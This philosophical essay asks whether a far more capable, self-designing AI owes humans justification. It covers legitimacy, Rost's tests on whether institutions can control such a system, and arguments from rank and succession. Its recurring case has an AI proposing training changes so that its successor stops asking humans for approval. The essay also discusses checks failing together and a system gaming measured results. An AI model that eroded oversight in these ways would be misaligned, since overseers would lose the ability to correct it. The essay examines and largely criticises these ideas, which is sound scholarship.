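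Philip Pettit's objection rests on freedom rather than on reasons. He defines freedom as non-domination: you are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you arbitrarily, whether or not they use it. A slave whose kind master leaves him alone is still not free. A perfect record would therefore not answer the objection to a system that people could not control, because it shows only how the system has used its power, not whether anyone could stop it from using that power differently.

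Pettit's standard may be too strict. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, thinks that removing all possibility of interference is neither achievable nor desirable. He would instead protect people against the risk of wrongful interference. By that standard, a good record counts in a system's favour. But to estimate the risk, people need to know something about how the system makes decisions. Its record from when humans could still overrule it may also be a poor guide to what it would do when they couldn't.

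### Rule by algorithm

Some of these worries already apply to ordinary software. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government organised around computer algorithms, whether or not humans remain involved. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it leaves less room for people to take part in decisions and understand them, and legitimate procedures must allow both.

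Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so books may sit next to kitchen appliances. Workers understand the purpose of the arrangement, and it is less wasteful than sorting shelves by subject, but they can't find anything without directions from the computer. Danaher fears that a series of sensible improvements could similarly leave people unable to find their own way around public institutions.

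Danaher thinks that when the state uses coercion, it owes citizens more than knowledge of a system's purpose and results. If a tax office uses an algorithm to find likely tax evaders, citizens know why it exists and can see whether it catches evaders. For Danaher, treating citizens as equals also means letting them examine and criticise the factors that the algorithm uses, though not every detail of its operation.

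Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should stop using algorithms. He thinks that both procedures and results matter to legitimacy, and that neither always outweighs the other. An algorithm might collect taxes that pay for hospitals, or treat minorities more fairly than officials do. He thinks good results like these can make up for some loss of understanding, though the loss remains.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opaque government is bad because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public, not because opacity itself makes a government illegitimate. Algorithms don't seem to be subject to these obligations in the same way, so Volkov thinks critics of algocracy need a different argument.

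One possible answer is that officials who hand a decision to an opaque algorithm keep all their own obligations, including the duty to give reasons, even though the algorithm has no such duty. This answer works for a tax office, where someone chose the software and can remove it, but it works less well for the tenth generation of a self-designing AI, whose design no official chose.

Whether people accept a system's authority also matters for practical reasons. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean the belief among those subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully. Social media companies gave people far more ways to publish and organise, but users still came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules. Abiri concludes that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. Even if the public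 would be mistaken to object, as a defender of better results could say, people who reject an authority often stop cooperating with it, which makes the results worse.

### Lazar's argument for a duty to explain

Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues that those who govern owe the public explanations even when their decisions are correct. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Anyone who uses such power to govern has to explain what they are using it for, how they use it, and who gave them the right, and good results are an answer only to the first question.

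His argument has roughly these steps:

1. For governing power to be legitimate, those who hold it have to follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it.
2. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether both conditions hold.
3. They can find out only if those in power can explain how they make their decisions.
4. So those in power owe the community explanations, even when their decisions are right.

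For the second step, Lazar imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies only them, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. He is a constable, but he can't prove it. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed.

The constable example is a good argument for making public who has authority. But it doesn't show that people need to know an authority's reasons, because the constable needs only a badge and doesn't have to explain why litter is bad.

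Another of Lazar's examples comes closer to showing that. A man makes every decision by his horoscope, and by luck his life goes very well. Someone else makes the same choices but understands why they are right. Lazar thinks that the second person governs his own life more fully, and that a community likewise governs itself less fully when its decisions come from a process it doesn't understand.

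However, a system's long record of success gives people a reason to follow it, which a horoscope doesn't. Similarly, a patient has a reason to follow a good doctor's advice even if she can't assess the medicine. Raz would say she is using her judgment in choosing to defer. She still has less control over her life than someone who understands the treatment, but more than the man with the horoscope. Lazar himself treats self-determination as a matter of degree.

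The explanations that Lazar asks for would tell people which rules a model applied, what evidence it used, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether a small change in the input would have changed the outcome, and who authorised it. People wouldn't need to know how the model works internally. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people notices demanding that they repay benefits. To see the problem, people only needed to know that the system had averaged their income over time, which Lazar says it should not have done.

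So a self-designing AI could still meet many of these demands even if its reasoning became incomprehensible. The hardest would be showing that it had acted for the right reasons, which Lazar also asks for where possible.

Lazar considers an objection, close to the view of Babic and colleagues, that justifying a decision should be enough, without explaining how it was made. He replies that a sound justification answers only his first question. If a judge took a bribe, the ruling may be correct, but the public can still object to how the judge reached it.

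Another objection is that most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar accepts this, but points out that researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, that patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and that doctors and patients both want the patient to get well. In many uses of AI, none of this is true. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts that he will reoffend, nobody can check whether he would have reoffended if released.

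Even on this reply, people would have much less reason to demand explanations if they could test a system's decisions as well as they can test medicines and had good reason to think it shared their aims. The remaining reason would be the value of understanding and controlling their own collective life, and people disagree about how much that is worth.

A further objection is that humans can't reliably explain their own decisions either. Lazar answers that institutions don't depend on officials knowing their own minds. An official can say what procedure she followed and what evidence she used, and others can check both. Another objection is that people would exploit a published algorithm. Lazar replies that those in power could explain it in private to the public's representatives. For example, an army should tell the elected representatives of the people it defends how it chooses targets,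 even though it wouldn't tell its enemies.

If Lazar is right, power over people brings a duty either to explain decisions or not to impose them. But he allows an exception for an extremely valuable goal that nobody can reach in a less objectionable way. That exception is relevant to Yampolskiy's complaint that restricting a system to decisions it can explain would make the results worse. The exception doesn't apply if the restriction only makes a successor a fraction of a percent slower, but it might if the restriction means going without a cure that would save a million people. Someone would still have to establish that the cure couldn't be reached through decisions the system can explain. If only the system could judge that, people would have to trust it about the claim that excused it from explaining itself.

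### Rost's six tests

Rost asks whether any institution could contain a system far more capable than the people it governs. He imagines an arrangement that should be easy to accept. The system has authority over one limited area, such as checking whether countries comply with treaties. Humans can suspend or replace it, they have to renew its mandate regularly, and it is at least trying to do its job. He then applies six tests, each of which he first tries out on an existing institution:

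| Test | What it requires | Existing case | Problem under a radical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A right to decide, beyond expertise | COMPAS scores in sentencing | People can't assess the system's reasons |
| Accountability | Openness, answers to questions, and sanctions | Central banks | Overseers can't judge its performance |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct it or shut it down | Dictators in ancient Rome | It may be able to resist |
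| Non-domination | People can contest what it does | The European Commission | Its greater ability gives it unchecked power |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels can't | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | It outperforms them at almost everything |
| Resilience | Other institutions survive its failure | Financial regulation since 2008 | Everything depends on one system |

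Rost finds lasting problems in four of the six. He thinks better institutions might fix the problems with subsidiarity and resilience, for example by using several systems that check one another, but that legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory. He thinks technical progress might solve the problems with accountability and corrigibility, though he has doubts about both.

Good results create the problem with subsidiarity. If a system does well in one area, a legislature may reasonably give it another, and then a third. Each step can be democratic and sensible, but eventually the legislature has little left to decide.

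#### Why the checks fail together

A weaker party can supervise a stronger one, as legislators do with central banks. Most legislators know far less about monetary policy than the bank's governor, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor in public with help from their own economists, and eventually appoint someone else. These checks are largely independent, so legislators can still question the governor if the bank's published minutes are evasive, and can still choose a new one if the answers are poor.

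Rost argues that under a radical gap, all of these checks would weaken together because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance. Overseers who can't judge it learn nothing from the system's published reasoning or its answers to questions, and they don't know when to impose a sanction. Three checks that each miss a fifth of bad decisions would together miss only 1 in 125 if their failures were independent, but 1 in 5 if they all missed the same ones.

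Part of Rost's conclusion is true by definition. He calls a gap radical when it undermines the ways people supervise existing institutions, so supervision under a radical gap is bound to suffer. The substantive claims are that a much more capable system would create such a gap, and that the checks would fail for the same reason.

The second claim is not entirely convincing. A legislature can dismiss a central bank governor without understanding interest rates. Rost accepts that sanctions are the easiest part of accountability to preserve, and his main concern is that the system might evade them, which would be a failure of control rather than understanding. People who understood nothing about the system's reasoning might still be able to switch it off, but they wouldn't know when to.

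#### The regress in judging results

Rost calls the argument from results the strongest case for letting AI govern, but thinks it leads to a regress. To know that a system produces better results, people have to evaluate the results independently, which requires good measures. To know whether the measures are good, they have to understand how the measures relate to what people value. A far more capable system might understand this better than anyone, and people would then have to rely on the system's own assessment of its results.

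Suppose a system runs a country's health service and average life expectancy rises by two years. Doctors might ask whether people are also healthier, whether the system has neglected some patients to treat others, and what would have happened without it. The system has changed the whole service, so no unchanged part is left for comparison. It may also have prioritized improving the figures people would look at.

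The regress doesn't always continue, because people can often judge a result directly. A patient knows whether her pain has gone, and a family knows whether it has its farm back. Results are hardest to judge when the harms are slow, hidden, or visible only by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The gradual loss of oversight after fifty training changes would be hard to notice, since the overseers might see only that projects were finishing sooner. Rost similarly suggests limiting a system's authority to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

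#### Whether the tests are rigged

Rost's tests come from democratic and republican theory, which already assumes that people should be able to understand and contest what their rulers do, so it may be unsurprising that a ruler nobody can understand fails them. Rost replies that existing institutions get different results on the tests, whereas rigged tests would have failed them all. Central banks largely pass on accountability, while COMPAS partly fails on legitimacy.

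But this shows only that the tests are fair to institutions run by humans, or simple enough for humans to understand. A French exam can separate good students from bad ones and still be the wrong test for someone who speaks only Japanese.

Rost's other reply is better. He makes the assumptions explicit and asks whether each failure is the fault of the system or the theory. Someone who rejects the assumptions can then say what should replace them. He thinks a more permissive theory would have to base legitimacy on outcomes alone and find some protection against domination that doesn't depend on people contesting decisions. It would still have to deal with the regress.

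### Who answers when nobody made the design

Suppose the overseers approve the training change, and a few generations later a successor destroys a hospital's records. The engineers who built the first system didn't design this one and couldn't have predicted what it would do. The overseers approved an ancestor of it. Its immediate predecessor designed it, but that predecessor may no longer be running, and it's unclear what holding it to account would mean. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm caused by learning machines that nobody could fully control or predict. Abiri warns of "governance by no one" when algorithmic power is exercised with no identifiable author, no stated reasons and no real review.

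The usual remedy is to have a human approve each decision. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), this protects people only if the reviewers have enough information, competence and time, and can actually refuse. A system's good track record makes these conditions harder to meet. An overseer who is right 80 times for every 95 times the system is right has good reason to approve whatever it recommends. If she does, people can blame her for a bad decision, but her approval adds no protection against one.

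*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes how people may give a system informal authority because they believe it is more competent than they are, whatever its official role. It also describes how the system's operators may bear a disproportionate share of the blame for failures, while the company that provides the system keeps more control than it admits.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that people need explanations to accept, challenge or overrule a decision, and so be responsible for it. Whether they need one depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on the use of AI. A rejected loan applicant needs to know why the bank turned her down, but nobody needs to know why a program predicts rain. The catch is that an explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable. Robbins thinks anyone who knew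 this could write the rules into ordinary software and would not need machine learning.

That seems too quick. A bank can know that it must ignore race and may consider missed payments without knowing how much weight to give each missed payment. People can often recognise a bad reason even if they couldn't have listed all the good ones. Still, Robbins's conclusion that opaque systems should not make decisions that call for an explanation is close to the duty to justify a decision or not impose it.

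An article in the National Law Review proposes borrowing an approach from financial regulation. A firm can't avoid liability for a malfunctioning trading algorithm by blaming the software, and it must name in advance the people who supervise the algorithm. Likewise, an AI company could name a senior person who answers for a system, has the power to pause it, and understands it well enough to know when to. The company could also require documented human approval before a model builds its successor.

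This would ensure that somebody pays for the damage. But "answering for" a design can also mean giving reasons for it, and a named executive may be no more able to do that than anyone else. If the system is far enough ahead of people, nobody will understand it well enough to know when to pause it. The executive could still refuse to approve a successor she didn't understand, if the company let her.

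The law already gives people some rights to explanations. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case from Austria, where a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people in this position have a right to know the procedure and principles that the assessing company actually applied to their data, which amounts to a right to a faithful explanation. Giving them a mathematical formula would not be enough, since most people couldn't understand it, but telling them how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides.

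Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by certain decisions made using high-risk AI systems, such as decisions about credit or jobs. Whoever used the system must clearly explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, in some cases to December 2027. The proposal did not list Article 86 among them, but the right covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little effect until those rules apply.

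Both rights belong to individuals and concern decisions about them. These rights would help a rejected loan applicant, but nobody could use them to demand an explanation of a training change, even one that eventually affected everyone. The duty Lazar describes is wider because those in power owe it to the whole community.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think it should do so in many cases. The article also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Also in late November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly favoured keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

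Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction fits Raz's conditions fairly well. People already want to arrive safely, hardly anyone thinks it essential to do the steering themselves, and a regulator can count crashes per million miles. So a passenger can reasonably let a car drive without hearing its reasons for changing lanes. In government, people disagree about what would count as a better result, and many think it important to take part in deciding.

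Designing a successor falls partly on both sides. The overseers asked the system to train a better model, and they can measure how fast that model finishes its projects, much as a regulator counts crashes. But by removing examples in which a successor stops to ask for approval, the system also affects how much say humans will have in later decisions.

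## The argument that greater minds owe lesser ones nothing

A builder who pours concrete over an ants' nest doesn't explain himself to the ants, and hardly anyone thinks he should. Some people expect a self-designing AI to treat humans the same way, and a few think it would be entitled to. Their argument doesn't depend on the system making better decisions. It depends on rank:

1. Humans don't have to justify themselves to ants.
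2. A far more capable system would stand to humans as humans stand to ants.
3. So the system wouldn't have to justify itself to humans.

### What it would do and what it may do

People often state the first premise as a fact about behaviour, that humans *don't* justify themselves to ants. At most, this supports a prediction that the system wouldn't justify itself to humans. It doesn't show that the system would be entitled not to. In some cities drivers hardly ever stop for pedestrians, but they still ought to.

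Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, a book about extraterrestrial life, makes both a prediction and a moral claim. He imagines aliens with higher orders of awareness than human consciousness and doubts that they would treat humans any better than humans treat animals with simpler minds. He adds that they might ignore humans altogether. He quotes the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who asked what the bees in a hive know of their keeper. Freitas makes the moral claim separately, when he discusses Kant's categorical imperative, roughly the rule that you should act only on principles you could want everyone to follow. He thinks this rule can't apply between beings of different orders of awareness, any more than it can guide people's dealings with beehives.

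I. J. Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, made the opposite prediction. In *The Chief Entities*, Good (1980) guesses that the most advanced beings in the galaxy, who might be machines, are sympathetic to all forms of life because they would have developed into a great variety of species. But he expects fear of retaliation to influence humans' dealings with aliens more than ethics does, "until we reach cosmic maturity". Humans probably couldn't retaliate against a far more capable system, so fear wouldn't restrain it.

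Whether the system ought to justify itself matters even if it never would. People deciding whether to build it would want to know if they would be creating something that wrongs everyone else.

### What people owe to animals

The first premise is true in the sense that a justification has to be given to someone who can assess it, and no ant can. But this doesn't mean that people may do anything they like to animals. A vet can't justify an operation to a dog, yet she would still be wrong to operate on a healthy dog just for practice.

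The philosopher T. M. Scanlon bases a large part of morality on justification. In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, he argues that people should treat one another only in ways permitted by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In one example, equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on a man called Jones and is giving him painful electric shocks. His rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon compares the objections one person at a time. Jones has a much stronger objection to the shocks than any single viewer has to missing part of the match, so the rescuers should free him, however many people are watching.

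Elmore (2021), in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality*, explains what Scanlon's theory implies for animals. Scanlon thinks people owe justification only to beings with judgment-sensitive attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, for which it makes sense to ask for reasons. A dog can feel pain, but it can't reconsider its intentions in the light of an argument. So for Scanlon, hurting a dog for no good reason is wrong because pain is bad, but it doesn't wrong the dog.

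Scanlon also describes an alternative in which a trustee speaks for the animal. If the trustee could reasonably reject a principle that let vets operate on healthy dogs for practice, the operation would wrong the dog itself. He accepts that his theory could include trustees for animals but doesn't adopt the idea, partly because a trustee would object only to the animal's pain, which people already have reason to avoid causing.

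Elmore thinks a trustee could object to more than pain. If someone feeds and plays with a dog for years and then kicks it, the trustee could also object that the person betrayed their relationship. When Elmore yells at his own dog over something trivial, he feels that he has wronged her and tries to make it up to her. He thinks people who don't feel this way are culturally biased, which makes his evidence hard to test, since any contrary feeling can count as bias. His other argument doesn't depend on feelings. Scanlon's theory depends on what people *could* reasonably reject if they thought carefully, whether or not they ever object, so it already relies on imagined objections for humans. Following the philosopher Matthew Talbert, Elmore finds it arbitrary to refuse them to animals.

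On either view, people should be able to justify their treatment of animals, whether to a trustee or to other humans who care about animal pain. So even if the system related to humans as humans relate to animals, it would still have to treat humans in ways it could justify to a well-informed representative.

If the system picked the humans' trustee, it would in effect be judging its own case. Humans could instead choose a separately built AI as their trustee while they can still test it. In the opening case, such a trustee might ask what humans would lose if the successor stopped asking for approval. But people who can still speak for themselves have good reason to refuse even a well-informed trustee.

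### Who has standing to ask

A self-designing AI might one day exceed humans in reasoning ability by as much as humans exceed ants. But humans, unlike ants, could still ask it to explain what it was doing.

The Yale philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks the ability to make such demands matters morally. Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You could point out that you are in pain, which gives anyone nearby a reason to move him. Or you could demand that he get off, which gives him what Darwall calls a second-personal reason, one that depends on your authority to make the demand. In 3:AM Magazine's *From the Second Person*, Darwall uses the interview itself as an example. By asking him a question, the interviewer presupposed some standing to ask it and expected him to treat the question as a reason to answer.

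Darwall calls the ability to make moral demands and respond to them second-personal competence. He holds that a being needs it to have moral obligations, and that it is enough to give a being the authority to hold others to theirs. This suggests a reply to the argument from rank:

1. Anyone who can make moral demands and respond to them has standing to hold others to their obligations.
2. Humans can do this, and would still be able to if a far more capable being existed.
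3. So humans would have standing to demand a justification from the system, if it had moral obligations.

On this view, humans have standing because of what they can do, so it doesn't matter how they compare with the system. If Darwall is right, the comparison with ants fails even if the gap in intelligence between the system and humans is as wide as the gap between humans and ants.

The condition in the last step matters because a system might be brilliant at designing successors but unable to treat a moral demand as anything more than human behaviour to predict. Such a system would owe humans nothing, but only because, like a storm, it couldn't have obligations. *A.I. and the Second-Person Standpoint*, an online post about Darwall's theory, points out that attitudes such as resentment presuppose someone who can understand and respond to moral demands. People would have no reason to resent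 such a system, but they could still resent whoever built it.

A defender of the argument from rank might reject the first step. Darwall supports it by arguing that anyone who makes a demand is committed to treating the other person as competent and as having authority too. A system that only predicted and steered humans, and never demanded anything of them, would avoid this commitment. To prove that it still owed them a justification, Darwall would need to show that competence gives people standing even with a being that never addresses them, which is harder.

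The system in the opening case isn't in that position. When the overseers rejected its proposal, it asked them why they wanted its successor to keep stopping for approval. If it was demanding an answer and not just collecting information, then on Darwall's account it was already treating them as people who could demand answers from it.

### Children and adults with cognitive disabilities

The ability to ask for reasons and understand them comes in degrees. A three-year-old can ask why she has to leave the park and understand that it is getting dark, but she can't follow an explanation of her parents' mortgage. Her parents owe her reasons that she can understand, and they owe her more of them as she grows up, although nobody could name the day this began.

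Her standing to ask may not come in degrees, though. The philosopher John Rawls compared equal moral status to being inside a circle, where a point near the edge is just as much inside as the centre. By analogy, two people who differ greatly in how well they reason can have the same standing to ask for a justification, though they may need different answers. A person's understanding can also vary widely by subject. The overseers may be unable to follow how the successor's network works but entirely able to judge whether it should ask before deleting a hospital's records.

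The treatment of adults with cognitive disabilities shows the danger of letting the more powerful party decide who can understand. Many of these adults can ask for reasons and assess them, especially if others use plain words, allow enough time, and let them bring someone they trust. Institutions have often assumed otherwise and made decisions about their homes, money and medical care without consulting them. In many cases, they could have understood a better explanation. Telling humans they couldn't understand its reasons would spare an AI system the work of explaining them, but the system might be making the same mistake as those institutions.

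Some people with profound disabilities will never make or answer a moral demand in words. Bauer and Svolba discuss the problem this raises for the view that humans have a special moral status because they are rational. Some humans, including infants, are no more rational than some animals, but most people believe these humans have the same claims as anyone else.

Darwall's theory can allow for obligations to those who lack the competence to make demands. He says competence is sufficient for standing, but doesn't claim it is necessary. Others can speak up for people who can't make demands themselves. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall thinks people have some obligations to the moral community as a whole, as well as to individuals.

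Scanlon uses trustees for severely disabled people. He thinks that being born to humans is a strong reason to treat them as owed justification, even if they never develop judgment-sensitive attitudes. Elmore objects that if belonging to the human species is enough, whatever someone's abilities, then Scanlon is guilty of speciesism, a prejudice in favour of one's own species.

This dispute affects what humans could say to the system. If humans owed each other justification only because they belonged to the same species, the system could reply that it was not human. Elmore's own view would give humans a better argument. He thinks others owe something to any being that has the capacity to form relationships, with their affection, expectations and disappointments. Humans would keep that capacity however far the system advanced. But a system that could not form relationships itself might see no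 reason to value the capacity.

Most people believe that a large difference in reasoning ability doesn't cancel what one human owes another. Anyone who thinks it would cancel what a self-designing AI owes humans has to explain why the two cases differ.

### Whether anything could rank above a person

One possible explanation is that all humans are persons, while the system might be something higher. Philosophers have debated this mostly when discussing drugs or genetic changes that might greatly enhance some humans.

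Allen Buchanan argues that moral status has a threshold. Everyone who can be accountable for reasons is a person, and all persons have equal status. A being that reasoned far better or behaved far more admirably than any human would deserve more admiration but wouldn't have higher status. Similarly, an adult who understands politics unusually well still gets one vote.

Jeff McMahan has raised a difficulty for this view. If abilities such as self-awareness and rationality put humans above other animals, it is not obvious why having much more of them would make no further difference. Buchanan can answer that accountability differs in kind from intelligence. Once a being can give and respond to reasons, others can address it as an equal, and greater intelligence doesn't change that.

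Nicholas Agar replies that humans may be unable to imagine a status above personhood, just as a mouse can't understand personhood. Humans' inability to describe a higher status is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. This is a fair point, but it gives no positive reason to expect that a higher status exists, and any system that wanted to claim one would find the argument convenient.

Agar worries about what "post-persons", beings with such a status, might be entitled to do. Many people accept experiments that kill animals to benefit humans. By the same reasoning, post-persons might be justified in sacrificing ordinary humans in emergencies and also for what he calls "supreme opportunities", which would bring post-persons significant benefits. He concludes that creating post-persons would be wrong.

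Agar's fear assumes that the existence of something higher would weaken humans' existing protections. But people who accept animal experiments usually think that animals never had a right not to be sacrificed for others' benefit, not that they lost it when humans came along. If humans have this right because of what they are, the existence of post-persons wouldn't take it away. Agar would be correct only if the right protects humans from their equals but not from their superiors.

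A higher status wouldn't remove the need for justification either. An ambulance has priority over other cars, but its driver still needs a good reason to go through a red light. Likewise, a system whose interests counted for more than a human's would still have to show that those interests were at stake and outweighed the human's.

The system might also have stronger claims without having a higher status. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) distinguish two kinds of digital mind. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and a super-patient has superhuman moral status. If a town's electricity could give one digital mind as much happiness as ten thousand human lives contain, someone who wanted to maximize well-being would give it the electricity, even if its status were no higher than a human's. Shulman and Bostrom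 point out that such minds could make the world better from an impartial point of view while making common moral norms much more demanding for everyone else.

An online post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. One mind might have an enormous claim, or a huge number of minds might each have an ordinary one. The difference matters for Scanlon's theory, which compares objections one at a time. If a million digital minds would each lose a moment's pleasure by leaving the town its electricity, they are like the football viewers, and none of them has an objection as strong as that of a resident who would freeze. But the resident has no such protection against a single mind with an enormous claim.

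A large claim of this kind depends on how well or badly a being's life can go, which is different from how intelligent it is. A system could redesign itself to be far more capable than humans and still never feel anything, in which case it would have no well-being to weigh against theirs.

### The case for replacing humans

Successionists think that more capable minds may rightly replace humans. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants, and that humans would eventually fade away like aged parents. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that succession is inevitable because nobody governs the whole world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will tend to gain power. Like Moravec's claim,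 this is a prediction, but Sutton also thinks people should welcome succession.

J. Storrs Hall makes a more explicitly moral argument in the essay *Ethics for Machines*. He thinks that if people can create machines that exceed them morally as well as intellectually, they have a duty to do so, because such machines would take better care of everything people value. The wider successionist case runs roughly as follows:

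1. Humanity is valuable for things such as its knowledge, creativity and goodness, not for its biology.
2. More capable minds could have more of these qualities.
3. So a future that belonged to them would be better than a human one.
4. So they may replace humans.

Opponents can accept much of the first step. Parents who adopt don't love a child less for having different genes, so people could presumably care about a mind made of different materials. But a person's life also matters to that person, regardless of whether someone else has more of some quality.

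The second step is only that more capable minds *could* have these qualities. In the opening case, the search selected for speed, which does not guarantee goodness.

The last step doesn't follow from the third. A family that would enjoy your house more and look after it better still has no right to throw you out. If a more talented nation proposed to replace a less talented one, most people would object without asking for evidence of its talent. The comparison with children also supports less than successionists need. Most parents accept that their children will outlive them, but this doesn't entitle the children to hasten their parents' deaths.

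Some successionists would agree. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) expects humanity's time as the ruling species to end, but he wants to build AI that promotes joy and growth and respects the choices of other beings. Humans who freely chose to hand control to such an AI would not be in the position of the evicted homeowner. But to choose freely, they would need to know what they were agreeing to and why.

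A further difficulty for Hall's version is that machines morally better than humans would presumably be better at treating weaker beings in ways they could justify. They would therefore be unlikely to think they owed humans nothing.

### Reciprocity and Good's rule

Some philosophers think duties have to be reciprocal, and conclude that no AI could owe humans anything, however capable it was. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, give the example of a business owner who demands that a bank employee judge her loan application on its merits. For this to be more than a personal preference, she has to accept that he could demand the same of her if their roles were reversed. Brand and Nannini argue that only beings of the same basic kind can reverse roles like this. An AI can't share duties with humans, they say, because it doesn't justify its actions by moral norms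 as humans do, and it has no fear of death or feeling of insecurity.

Brand and Nannini argue that explanations matter because of what humans owe one another. A bank employee who approves an AI's recommendation without knowing the reasons for it can tell the applicant only that "the AI said so", and she is acting as the AI's instrument. An explanation lets her decide whether the reasons are good and, if they are, adopt them as her own.

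This account works well for the overseers, who answer to everyone their approval affects, but less well for later generations of a self-designing AI, once no human approves the decisions. Brand and Nannini may also ask too much of role reversal. A man can consider how he would want a doctor to treat him if he were pregnant, although he never will be. Brand and Nannini set aside children and animals as special cases, and say AI differs because it fills positions of authority that rational adults normally hold. But filling those positions seems to be a reason to expect more from an AI, not to excuse it.

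If humans owe each other reasons because they share a moral relationship, refusing to give reasons doesn't put anyone outside morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon thinks that people who don't care whether their actions are justifiable keep their basic rights, including the right not to be hurt or killed. Others may stop trusting them and refuse to make agreements with them or help with their projects. If the system had moral status but would not justify its proposal, the overseers could likewise refuse to approve the proposal, but they would not be free to treat the system however they liked.

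Another kind of role reversal suits beings of unequal ability. In 1993 Vernor Vinge credited Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. The attribution is uncertain because Vinge remembered hearing of the rule in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had stated it. The rule doesn't appear in Good's *The Chief Entities*, where one might expect to find it.

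A related rule with a clearer source is the lawyer Andrew Haley's proposal to treat other beings as *they* wish to be treated. Time magazine reported in 1956 that he had told an astronautical congress in Rome that the golden rule might fail between humans and aliens, because what humans would want in the aliens' place might be bad for the aliens. Freitas lists later proposals, including one from 1960 that limits such law to beings capable of moral decisions and free will. Under that proposal, humans would oversee insect-like aliens but would qualify for protection themselves.

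The two rules could lead to different results. Many people want to know the reasons for decisions that affect them, so Haley's rule would give the system a reason to explain its decisions. Under the rule credited to Good, whether it should do so depends on what it would want from something more capable. If it would be content with good treatment and no explanation, it could offer humans the same.

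Vinge found it hard to say what anyone would gain by following Good's rule, because superiors don't reward people for how they treat their inferiors. A self-designing AI might gain something, though, because it chooses what its successor learns. If it teaches its successor that greater minds owe lesser ones nothing, the successor may apply that belief to the AI that trained it. This gives the AI a reason to teach the opposite only if it cares how its successor will treat it. The training change in the opening case would teach the successor to ask less often for the approval of less capable minds, which will include the AI once the successor is running.

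## Whether humans could justify their values to the system

When the overseers in the opening case rejected the training change, the system asked them why they wanted its successor to keep stopping for approval. They could answer that they want a chance to prevent mistakes that would hurt people. The system might then ask why humans should decide what counts as a mistake, or why it matters if people get hurt. If it found no answer convincing, it might eventually ask why it should let humans survive.

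Humans wouldn't owe the system an answer to every one of these questions. Nobody has to justify being alive, though anyone who wants to kill a person has to justify that. People don't usually have to justify their values either. A man who loves opera doesn't have to defend his taste to his neighbours unless he disturbs them by playing it loudly at night. Human control over the system also affects someone else if the system has moral status, so people who restrict it, retrain it or switch it off would then owe it a reason.

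If the system has no moral status, humans owe it nothing, but they may still need its cooperation. Some people think giving it reasons would be wasted effort, because a capable enough mind would work out the right values without help. Others think no human reason could be relied on to influence it.

### Whether it would find moral truth by itself

The argument that human reasons would be unnecessary runs as follows:

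1. There are moral facts, which don't depend on what anyone happens to think or want.
2. A sufficiently intelligent system would discover them, as it would discover the facts of physics.
3. A system that discovered them would act on them.
4. So humans wouldn't need to justify their values to it. It would already know which of those values were correct, and it shouldn't adopt the others.

Philosophers call the first premise moral realism, and they still disagree about whether it is true. Even if it is, greater intelligence might not be enough to find the moral facts, because there is no agreed way to test a moral claim by experiment. But a very intelligent system could probably correct many moral mistakes. People have often defended cruelty with false beliefs about its victims, for example that they feel less pain, and a system could discover these errors.

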